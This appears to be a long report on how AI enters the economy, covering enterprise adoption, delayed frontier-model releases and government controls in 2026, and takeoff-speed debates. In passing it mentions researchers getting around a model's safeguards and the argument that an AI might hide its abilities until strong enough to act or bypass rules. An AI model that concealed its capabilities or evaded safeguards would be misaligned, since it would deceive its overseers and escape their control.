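Coding agents seem to have spread faster than agents for other work. Among organisations with yearly revenue above $1 billion, 31 percent were scaling coding agents and 40 percent were scaling agents of some kind. If the 40 percent includes the 31 percent, at most 9 percent were scaling agents only for other work. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and restore the old version if it doesn't, while an accountant who sends a client the wrong tax return can't undo the mistake so easily.

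So far, agents have mostly helped firms that already had people to set them up. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 percent. If agents already made integration easy, smaller organisations should benefit most, because few of them have programmers of their own. Large organisations can also spread the cost of an agent over more work, which may explain part of the gap.

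### OpenAI's engineers for hire

On May 11, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, which places engineers inside customers' organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI ramps up enterprise AI push with new consultancy launch*, these engineers look for where AI would help most and redesign "critical workflows" around it. Timothy Bresnahan would call this work co-invention, and OpenAI is selling the services of human engineers to do it.

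The new company began by agreeing to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, according to CIO&Leader's *OpenAI starts new deployment business; acquires Tomoro to scale enterprise AI rollouts*. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would give it hundreds of engineers in total, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). OpenAI also offers large customers a programme in which the engineers help the customer's staff design systems and implement rules for using them.

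Hundreds of engineers are too few to reorganise an economy. If OpenAI has 500, working in teams of five, and each team spends six months with a customer, they can serve 200 customers a year. To serve 20,000 a year, OpenAI would need 50,000 engineers or models that could do 99 percent of the engineers' work.

OpenAI lent engineers to John Deere in 2025, and a year later, with better models, OpenAI wanted many more engineers for this kind of work. But demand for help may have grown because more firms now want to hand over important work to AI, not because each firm needs more help. OpenAI can also use what its engineers learn to automate part of their job. The number of engineer hours each new customer needs would show whether AI is taking over integration.

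A firm doesn't have to get this help from a frontier developer. Tomoro and Northslope were independent until OpenAI bought them, and other consultants can install any developer's model.

### Why a good model still has to earn trust

A firm that delegates work to AI needs to know that the model makes few mistakes. Better technology can reduce the mistakes without giving the firm that knowledge. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 84 percent of firms using AI had people check or contribute to its output, and 67 percent said this human input was significant.

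Suppose our forty-person accounting firm will stop checking every tax return once it is confident that the model gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. If the model's true error rate is p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it completes n returns without a mistake is

(1 − p)^n

If p is one in 1,000, this chance falls to 5 percent after about 3,000 returns, so the firm would need to check roughly that many and find no errors. At 1,500 returns a year, this would take two tax seasons, even if the model were flawless from the first day.

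Firms could shorten the wait by pooling their results. A hundred similar firms using the same model would each have to check only 30 returns. Pooling is easier when there are few developers, because more firms then use the same model. But a firm with unusual clients can't rely much on other firms' records, and a developer that replaces its model every few months makes part of the record obsolete.

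An AI could also check the returns much faster than an accountant. The firm would then need evidence that the checker catches mistakes, including any that both systems tend to make.

### Liability, law and consent

An architecture practice asked DSIT's interviewers who would be liable if an AI tool made a design mistake that affected a building's safety. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but it wouldn't settle who was liable for them.

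AI could make the risk of its own mistakes cheaper to insure. If a wrong tax return costs $20,000 to correct and the model gets one in 1,000 wrong, the expected cost is $20 a return. A developer could promise to pay for corrections and raise its price slightly to cover them. Insurers or developers would first want a record of the model's mistakes, so this solution still depends on the slow work of checking its output. Insurance also can't help where the law requires a qualified person to approve the work.

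Employees may object more as AI improves. Someone at a small construction business told DSIT they didn't know what AI could do for them "without losing one of us doing it". A drop-in AI worker would threaten jobs in such a firm, unlike a chatbot that drafts letters. A small retailer worried about losing the personal contact its customers valued. An AI could replace that contact only if customers accepted it.

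Large companies also have their own procedures for approving a purchase. Dario Amodei told Patel that some of Anthropic's customers shortened theirs to get Claude Code sooner, so managers will hurry if they expect to gain enough. They can't shorten a regulator's procedures in the same way.

### How much time AI could save

A simple formula shows how far AI could speed up adoption if it could do only part of the work. Let T be the time a firm needs today, p the share of that time that AI can shorten, and s the number of times faster AI makes that part. The new total is

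T × (1 − p + p/s)

Computer engineers call this reasoning Amdahl's law. Suppose the accounting firm needs five years to rebuild its work around AI: three for planning, programming and training, one for checking the results, and one for getting approval from its insurer and professional body. AI can speed up the first three years, so p is 0.6.

| How much faster AI does its part | Total time |
|---|---|
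| No faster | 5 years |
| 3 times | 3 years |
| 10 times | 2.3 years |
| 100 times | About 2 years |

A threefold speed-up saves two years, while going from 10 to 100 times saves about three months. The firm could save more time by asking for approval while it checks the results, which would bring the total close to one year.

AI might also make adoption more sudden. Firms now take different amounts of time to find skilled people and connect their systems, which spreads adoption over many years. If AI removed these differences, thousands of accounting firms could be ready at about the same time and all switch in the month their professional body changed its rules. The timing would depend on the professional body, not on a model release.

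### What both sides expect before and after "strong AGI"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also disagree with Daniel Kokotajlo about how better AI affects adoption. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. That July, people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years at a two-day workshop but found none. In November 2025, they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists what they agree on.

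Much of the statement depends on the term "strong AGI", which means AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect adoption to remain fairly gradual until such AI exists. Industries will hand over tasks one at a time, as they become convinced that AI is reliable and build the workflows it needs. People whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to move to other tasks, because completing the work as a whole will still require something that AI can't do.

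Both sides also agree that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not behave like a normal technology. By definition, it would learn new tasks better than the people it displaced, so they could no longer move to the remaining work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed in that case.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues add that AI might stop being a normal technology a little earlier, especially if years pass between AI matching the best people at many jobs and matching them at nearly all. During those years, an AI as good as the best human bookkeeper could transform accounting while AI still did poorly at other work.

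Both sides therefore expected the gradual adoption that recent surveys have found so far. It is evidence against the view that today's models would transform the economy at once, but we can't use it to judge whether Kokotajlo or Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what comes later.

### Where they disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor see strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and don't think developers can build it in a laboratory, for instance by training larger language models. On this view, an AI that passes every accounting exam can't replace an accountant until it has worked with real clients, made mistakes and improved, which takes time. Adoption would then be part of building strong AGI, so developers couldn't finish it first and then release it all at once into an unprepared economy.

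Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect steady progress that speeds up sharply once AI can do all of AI research. Developers could then build strong AGI mostly inside their own companies, and it would learn each new job at least as quickly as a talented person. They are unsure when this will happen but think it more likely than not within a decade.

Booking a flight is a small example of the disagreement. Neither side would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't do this on an ordinary website as reliably as a travel agent, who never sends a customer to London instead of Paris. But Kokotajlo's group thought developers would plausibly fix such failures within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. Models have improved a great deal since then, but rare failures are harder to find and fix than common ones.

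One commenter on the statement doubted that feedback would be scarce, since AI systems are already in use everywhere and people produce huge amounts of data online. The commenter also asked whether an AI would need 10,000 examples or only ten to learn to book complicated trips. The answer is important to the dispute because internet data may not help much with work that nobody writes down, but an AI that learned from ten examples could pick up such work on the job, as a new employee does.

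The answer also determines how much the number of developers matters. Suppose 4,000 accounting firms each have five disputed tax returns a year, and their contracts let developers learn from them. A single developer serving all the firms would see 20,000 disputes a year, while a hundred developers serving 40 firms each would see 200 apiece. If a model needs 10,000 examples, the single developer would have enough in six months, but each of the hundred would need 50 years unless they shared their data. If ten examples are enough, even the smaller developers would have them within three weeks. In either case, if the tax authority takes two years to decide each dispute, every developer has to wait that long to learn who was right.

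Concentrated development could therefore speed up adoption if AI needs a lot of practice, because a few large developers would collect experience faster. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow in that case. If AI needs little practice, the economy could change quickly whether there are three developers or a hundred. The disagreement is about how well AI can learn, which can't be determined from the number of companies building it.

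## How long frontier models are held back, and how soon rivals match them

Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the public got a model of the same class three and a half months later. Within three weeks of that release, OpenAI announced a model with a similar ability to find security holes. On this evidence, a single developer can keep a new ability from the public for months, but probably not for years.

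### Five delays

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in steps. By August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, had trained their own model as large as the full GPT-2, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

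GPT-4 reached the public about seven months after its training ended. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (a document on a model's abilities and risks) dates the end of training to August 2022. The company spent the following months testing the model and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Microsoft was using a version in its Bing search engine by February 2023, and paying ChatGPT subscribers got GPT-4 in March.

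| Model | Held back | Length | Main reason | Who had access | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February to November 2019 | Nearly 9 months | Fear of fake news and spam | Selected researchers | OpenAI saw little misuse |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 to March 2023 | About 7 months | Safety testing and further training | OpenAI, outside testers and Microsoft | OpenAI finished preparing it |
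| Claude Mythos Preview | From February 24, 2026 | 3.5 months, until a similar model came out | Skill at finding security holes | Anthropic, then about 50 organisations, later about 200 | Anthropic released Fable 5 with new safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1, 2026 | 19 days | US export controls | No customers | The government lifted the controls |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9, 2026 | 13 days | A request from the US government | About 20 partners | The government approved a wider release |

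These lengths are not strictly comparable. The count for GPT-4 starts at the end of training, and the count for Mythos Preview starts when staff began using it. The count for GPT-5.6 starts only with OpenAI's announcement, so thirteen days is a minimum. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had already spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in its safeguards.

### Claude Mythos Preview

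Before most of its staff could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, the first time it had done such a review. It then kept the model from the public, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. No rule required this, and the system card says the decision did not follow from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models. A company with different managers might have sold the same model in February.

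Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, would use the model to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* compared this with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2. OpenAI had acted on a general worry about what a text generator might do, whereas Anthropic already had a list of specific flaws that criminals could have exploited.

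On June 2, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use. Access to Mythos-class models had grown from about 50 organisations to 200 in eight weeks, and then to anyone willing to pay a week after that. This was much less gradual than supporters of gradual exposure recommend.

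The partners' experience also shows that access alone can achieve little. They had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June, but confirming, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. An accounting firm would have more to learn than these partners, which were among the most technically skilled organisations in the world and were using the model for a task it was unusually good at.

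Some effects reached the public before any model did. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The maintainers fixed it, and everyone who installed the update became a little safer without using the model.

Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity rely on smaller AI systems called classifiers, which check each conversation for dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. The general public waited three and a half months to use a Mythos-class model for most work, and after seven months still could not use one for the most sensitive security work.

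### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US Commerce Department restricted it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was available to "hundreds of millions of people".

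The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company ran the same tests on them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also rejects more harmless programming requests.

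On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored the model the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

This is the clearest demonstration so far that central supply can speed a model's withdrawal as well as its release. The government removed a model from the whole market in an evening with one letter. If a hundred developers had each served 1 percent of users, the same letter would have affected only that 1 percent. But Anthropic kept its older models running, so most customers lost only the improvement they had gained that week. A shutdown during tax season would have been far more serious for our accounting firm if it had spent two years building its procedures around Fable 5. The risk of another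 shutdown gives firms a reason to keep a second supplier, or to wait before handing over important work.

### A short list of approved customers

OpenAI announced three versions of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the most capable being Sol, but released them only to a small group of partners. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the government had approved each partner by name. OpenAI was vaguer about who had chosen them, saying in its announcement that it had shared their participation with the government.

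The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, carried out the review. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, and Sam Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks. On July 9, GPT-5.6 became the first American frontier model the government cleared for general release through a formal review, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026).

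At the end of June, the government was restricting the strongest new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The public got Fable 5 back on July 1 and GPT-5.6 on July 9. The delays were too short for much progress to accumulate, but they show that a government can hold back several leading developers at once, which a large jump in capability would require.

### An order that was voluntary on paper

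President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2, ten days before the action against Fable 5. It called for a framework under which AI companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The legal journal Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licence unless an existing law or a new act of Congress authorised it.

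But the government already had export powers, and it used them against Anthropic. A company that declined to join a voluntary scheme would have to consider whether officials might restrict its next model the same way. On the day OpenAI announced its limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created compulsory licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion, although the two think tanks usually disagree about regulation. So did Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026.

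In June, two developers needed the government's agreement before they could serve the public, and in that respect the arrangement strongly resembled licensing. An ordinary licensing system would also include published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

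Uncertainty may be worse for customers than the delay, because they can't plan without a release date. Both developers asked for a more predictable process. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with transparent procedures. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as a temporary step but objected to making it the normal process.

A thirty-day review would not slow diffusion much. If capability doubled every six months, a thirty-day delay would leave released models about 11 percent less capable than they would otherwise be, and the gap would be smaller if the review overlapped with the company's own tests. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. Delays of 13 and 19 days give a foreign rival little time to catch up, but a foreign customer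 who lost access overnight might still choose a supplier that Washington couldn't block.

### How far ahead the internal models are

For 105 days, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview while the public had no model of its class. This is a rare measurement of the gap between the models a developer uses itself and those it sells. The system card describes an increase in ability above the company's earlier trend, so the gap was larger than 105 days of progress at the earlier rate would have produced.

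A gap like this would matter more if it widened because a company used its best model to build the next one. Anthropic tested whether AI had sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and concluded that it had not. It attributed the larger-than-usual improvement to other causes, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Outsiders can measure how long a model was held back only if its developer discloses it. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training ended, and revealed when training had ended only after the release. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview six weeks after staff began using the model, the first time it had published one without a general release. The range of three to seven months therefore reflects only what companies have disclosed about models they later announced. Developers may have held back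 other models for longer, including some that were too expensive to sell or were replaced before release.

### How soon another developer catches up

If the first developer refuses to share a model at all, the time a rival needs to match it matters more than the release delay.

| Model | First developer had it | Someone else had a comparable one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | August 2019, Gokaslan and Cohen | 6 months |
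| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | 19 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 months |

GPT-4 had the longest lead because few organisations then had the computers or the staff to train a model that large. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus a year after GPT-4 became publicly available, and it beat GPT-4 on most common tests. OpenAI had kept improving its models in the meantime, so the table shows how long rivals took to match an old model, which is not the same as overtaking OpenAI.

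The comparison between Mythos Preview and Sol is less certain. OpenAI reported that Sol was "competitive" with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called Sol comparable to the later Mythos 5. Neither source shows that Sol and Mythos Preview were equally good at other work.

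OpenAI's Sol matched the result at a lower price. On ExploitBench, it used about a third as many output tokens as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had set a price of $125 per million output tokens for partners who used up their free credits, compared with $30 for Sol. A security team that needed 3 million output tokens from Mythos Preview would have paid $375, while Sol could have done similar work with 1 million tokens for $30. When a rival catches up, as OpenAI did after four months, the first developer can lose both its lead and the high price it might charge as the sole supplier.

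A developer's lead over its closest rival can be much shorter than its lead over the rest of the industry. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without good safeguards. OpenAI, one of the best-funded of these companies, announced its model 24 days later. The estimate of 6 to 12 months may still be right for the other companies.

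### The gap to open-weight models

Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months on an index that combines many tests.

That estimate is more than a year old, and test scores can make the gap look smaller than it is for real work. Developers can train a model to do well on familiar kinds of questions, but an accounting firm needs it to handle client records unlike anything in a test. Anthropic's experiments with the Amazon technique are also weak evidence about the current gap, because the flaws that both Kimi K2.7 and Fable 5 found were minor ones that much weaker closed models could also find.

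A model several months behind the best can be good enough to build a business on. In November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, that use Chinese open-weight models. The companies chose them because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

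The chairmen considered this a security risk. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead. They also warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years. This seems to conflict with payment data showing that firms can change AI suppliers quickly, but the speed may depend on how much a firm has built around the model. A company can simply cancel a chatbot subscription, but it has much more to redo if it has trained its own version of an open model and put it inside a product.

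American developers could therefore lose some of their power to withhold AI even if they kept a technical lead. If they all held back their next models, customers could use slightly weaker open models, which anyone could improve without permission.

### Distillation and chips

American officials and AI companies disagree with their Chinese counterparts about how much of this catching up comes from distillation (training on a stronger model's answers). On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Kimi's developer Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

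Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. One American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. All of them spoke anonymously, and none gave a measurement that could settle the disagreement.

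How long a developer can hold a capability back depends partly on whether its rivals rely on distillation. Keeping a model private stops those that do, but a rival with its own research can continue. OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic named for Mythos Preview, which suggests OpenAI reached a similar level mostly through its own work. Distillation probably matters more for the gap between the leading group and everyone else than for a leader's advantage over its closest rival.

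A new American rule may widen that gap. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, where import restrictions didn't apply. Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips have needed an American licence if they are for data centres that supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources.

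Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model every six months, and each one matches the best American model of three months earlier. Its newest model is three months behind on release day and nine months behind just before the next release, or six on average. If it can release only once a year, the gap ranges from three months to fifteen and averages nine. The gap would be smaller if several Chinese developers released models in different months. The rule is too new to know how strictly the government will enforce it or how many licences it will grant.

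### Whether there will still be only a few developers

Economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) why so few companies develop frontier models. The same model can write software, answer legal questions and summarise medical notes, so a large developer can spread the high cost of training over customers in many industries.

Suppose training a frontier model costs $5 billion, and customers pay developers $12 billion more than it costs to serve them. Two equal developers would each get $6 billion of that surplus and cover their training costs, but with a third, all of them would lose money. If the next model costs $15 billion to train and the surplus doubles to $24 billion, only one developer can cover its costs. Whether the industry becomes more concentrated depends on whether training costs grow faster than the surplus.

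Korinek and Vipra nevertheless found fierce competition among the leading companies. They worried that the market might tip, with one company's advantage growing until others could no longer keep up. They also worried about large technology companies that control several stages, such as the cloud computers, the model and the office software that uses it. Such a company could give its own model better access to customers than it gives a rival's.

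The evidence from 2026 doesn't show one company coming to dominate the market. OpenAI matched at least part of a major advance within months, and businesses changed suppliers in large numbers. But neither fact guarantees future competition. If AI starts to do most AI research, a four-month lead could let one company make several further advances before its nearest rival reached the first. Distillation and open-weight models help rivals catch up by letting them avoid part of the cost of training. American policymakers are trying to restrict both, which could leave fewer companies able to supply the best models.

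### How long one developer could hold out

We can use the 2026 release dates to estimate how much Anthropic's decision affected when the public got access. Fable 5 came out on June 9. If Anthropic had kept every Mythos-class model to itself, the public would still have had GPT-5.6 on July 9, thirty days later. Anthropic alone could decide whether the public got such a model in February or June, but by June it had little power to delay access much longer.

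This estimate assumes that OpenAI would have kept to the same schedule. It might have waited without pressure from Fable 5, or hurried if it had seen a chance to be first. The comparison also assumes that GPT-5.6 is Fable 5's equal. For an ability that only one company knew how to produce, GPT-4's 19-month lead may be a better guide.

Together, the cases suggest that one company could keep an ability from the public for about four to six months when a rival is close behind, and for a year and a half when none is. If every leading American developer held back, they could keep the ability from the public only until a Chinese company published an open-weight model that matched it. On Epoch AI's older estimates, that could take from three months to almost two years. The chip rule might push the delay towards the longer end of that range, as might a decision by Chinese companies or their government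 to keep the best models private too.

### No economic jump after the delays so far

None of these delays ended in a visible jump in economic data. GPT-4 is the best candidate, but the surge in firms paying for AI started earlier, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT first ran on a weaker model, although OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 three months before the launch. GPT-4 came out during the surge, so it may have contributed.

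The releases of summer 2026 had even less visible effect on adoption. The Census Bureau's surveys show no jump after Fable 5 returned on July 1 or GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, and adoption had started to grow faster before either date.

The delays may also have been too short to test the idea properly. Three and a half months of progress is a small amount to release at once, and most firms couldn't prepare because they didn't know what Fable 5 could do until they could buy it. Any jump would appear in the amount of work firms hand over to AI before it appeared in output. The latest figures for AI's share of working hours come from spring 2026, before the public could use any of these models.

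## What growth models and forecasters expect

The median economist in a 2026 survey expects the US economy to grow by about 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. That is about as fast as it grew in the 1990s. Some AI researchers expect such AI to make output double every year. The two groups disagree partly about how soon firms would use it, and some of the best-known growth models include no delay.

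### Christiano's test

At today's pace, world output takes about 25 years to double. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. Those doublings require annual growth of about 19 percent and 100 percent, so he expected several years of growth far faster than any the world economy has had, followed by even faster growth. A takeoff in either the 2030s or the 2090s could meet his definition.

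Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Christiano's reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff. Before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, someone can probably build a slightly worse one, which would still be worth a great deal. If investors would pay for an AI that could take over the world, they would also have paid half as much six months earlier for one that could only transform it. Christiano also pointed out that British output rose along a fairly smooth curve even through the Industrial Revolution.

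He applied the same reasoning to adoption. Firms are slow to deploy current AI and will be quick to deploy very powerful AI, so there should be a period in between when they deploy AI at an intermediate speed.

An economy can pass this test and still seem to change abruptly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical economy in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output. In such an economy, AI output might triple every year while human output grows by 3 percent.

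| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6 percent |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11 percent |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24 percent |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53 percent |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102 percent |

Output more than doubles between years 0 and 4 and doubles again in year 5, so this economy passes the test of completing a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. But growth in year 1 is only that of a good year, and four years later output doubles in twelve months. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only about an eighth as much as people did, and no four-year doubling would come before it.

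### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, replied to the essay in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that every powerful AI will have weaker predecessors, but denied that a predecessor with 95 percent of the powerful AI's technology must have a large share of its effect.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear reactor. If each neutron in a chain reaction produces an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out. If it produces 1.001, the reaction grows. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, the first reaction would have almost none left after 10,000 rounds, while the second would have about 22 million. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI could behave the same way, with a small technical advance making the difference between progress that dies out and runaway progress.

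He also cited human evolution. Chimpanzees' brains share most of their design with human brains, but chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of people's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left large improvements unused. AI developers are trying to make useful products and would adopt such improvements as soon as they found them. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was convinced that the chimpanzee example should not count for much. Christiano still put the chance of a sudden takeoff at about one in three.

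Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI's abilities arrive in jumps by asking workers to judge its performance on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. Across more than 17,000 evaluations, they found steady improvement on many tasks at once and little sign of abrupt surges on a few. This supports Christiano's view of how abilities have grown so far. The finding is weaker evidence about AI that improves itself, because a chain reaction would also look unremarkable until it crossed the threshold.

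### How regulation could keep growth low

Yudkowsky also argued that even if AI improves smoothly, laws and slow institutions could keep its economic effect small until it became powerful enough to overcome them. He pointed out that governments could already raise output by allowing more immigration and housebuilding, but choose not to. AI that translated perfectly would leave immigration law unchanged. AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would save little time if people could already design one in a day and then had to wait for approval.

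On this view, growth stays near its usual rate until an AI can bypass the rules. Yudkowsky expected that AI to kill everyone, so he was not predicting an economic boom. Alexander adds in his summary that an AI might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act, which would also keep them from showing up in the growth figures.

Regulation might greatly limit how much AI raises total output. Suppose rules keep AI out of four-fifths of the economy, and output there stays the same. If AI doubles output in the remaining fifth, total output rises by only 20 percent. For total output to double, that fifth would have to produce six times as much, and it would have to do so within four years to meet Christiano's criterion.

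But the test uses world output, which a few large countries with looser rules could raise quickly even if others held back. Many firms also need no permission to use AI. In one survey, only about a fifth of British firms found unclear regulation a significant obstacle in 2025, although the survey left out most of health care and education. Regulation seems more likely to make AI's effect uneven than to keep it close to zero everywhere.

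Daniel Kokotajlo's hoarding scenario would also produce low growth followed by a jump, but the cause would be the AI's owners withholding it.

### Models without an adoption delay

Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) is the best-known attempt to calculate the length of a takeoff. It estimates the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. In Davidson's model, AI does a growing share of the research on chips and software. Better chips and software allow larger and more efficient training runs, which produce AI that can do more of the research.

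Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives Davidson's best guess for the length of takeoff as about three years. That estimate depends heavily on how much computing it takes to train an AI that can do everything. His median was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. If the true figure were 10^31, a hundred thousand times less, he would put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at about 40 percent, and in under three years at about 70 percent.

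These figures describe what AI could do. By "readily", Davidson meant that firms could profitably hand over a task with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. The model assumes no lag between developing AI and using it. On that assumption, the median time for world output to double is about 21 years a decade before full automation. It falls to 8 years with five years to go, 2.4 years with two to go, and about eight months with one to go. Davidson distinguished a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, and thought deployment decisions affected the takeoff in impact much more.

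How quickly AI enters the economy depends heavily on whether the adoption lag stays the same as AI improves. Suppose AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 3.

| Lag for the first 20 percent of tasks | Lag for the last tasks | Firms use AI for 20 percent | Firms use AI for everything | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Year 0 | Year 3 | 3 years |
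| 5 years | 5 years | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | Year 5 | Year 5.5 | 6 months |
| 1 year | 5 years | Year 1 | Year 8 | 7 years |

A constant lag between AI progress and adoption delays the economic effect without changing how sudden it is. The effect is more sudden than the progress behind it if later models are much easier to adopt, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expected of drop-in workers, and more gradual if the last tasks to be automated are the ones that laws protect most strongly. Adding a single average delay to Davidson's model would therefore miss how changes in the lag make AI's entry more or less sudden.

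Another model, GATE, published by Epoch AI in 2025, combines a model of how computing power and better algorithms improve AI with a model of economic growth in which people divide their income between consumption and investment in AI. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

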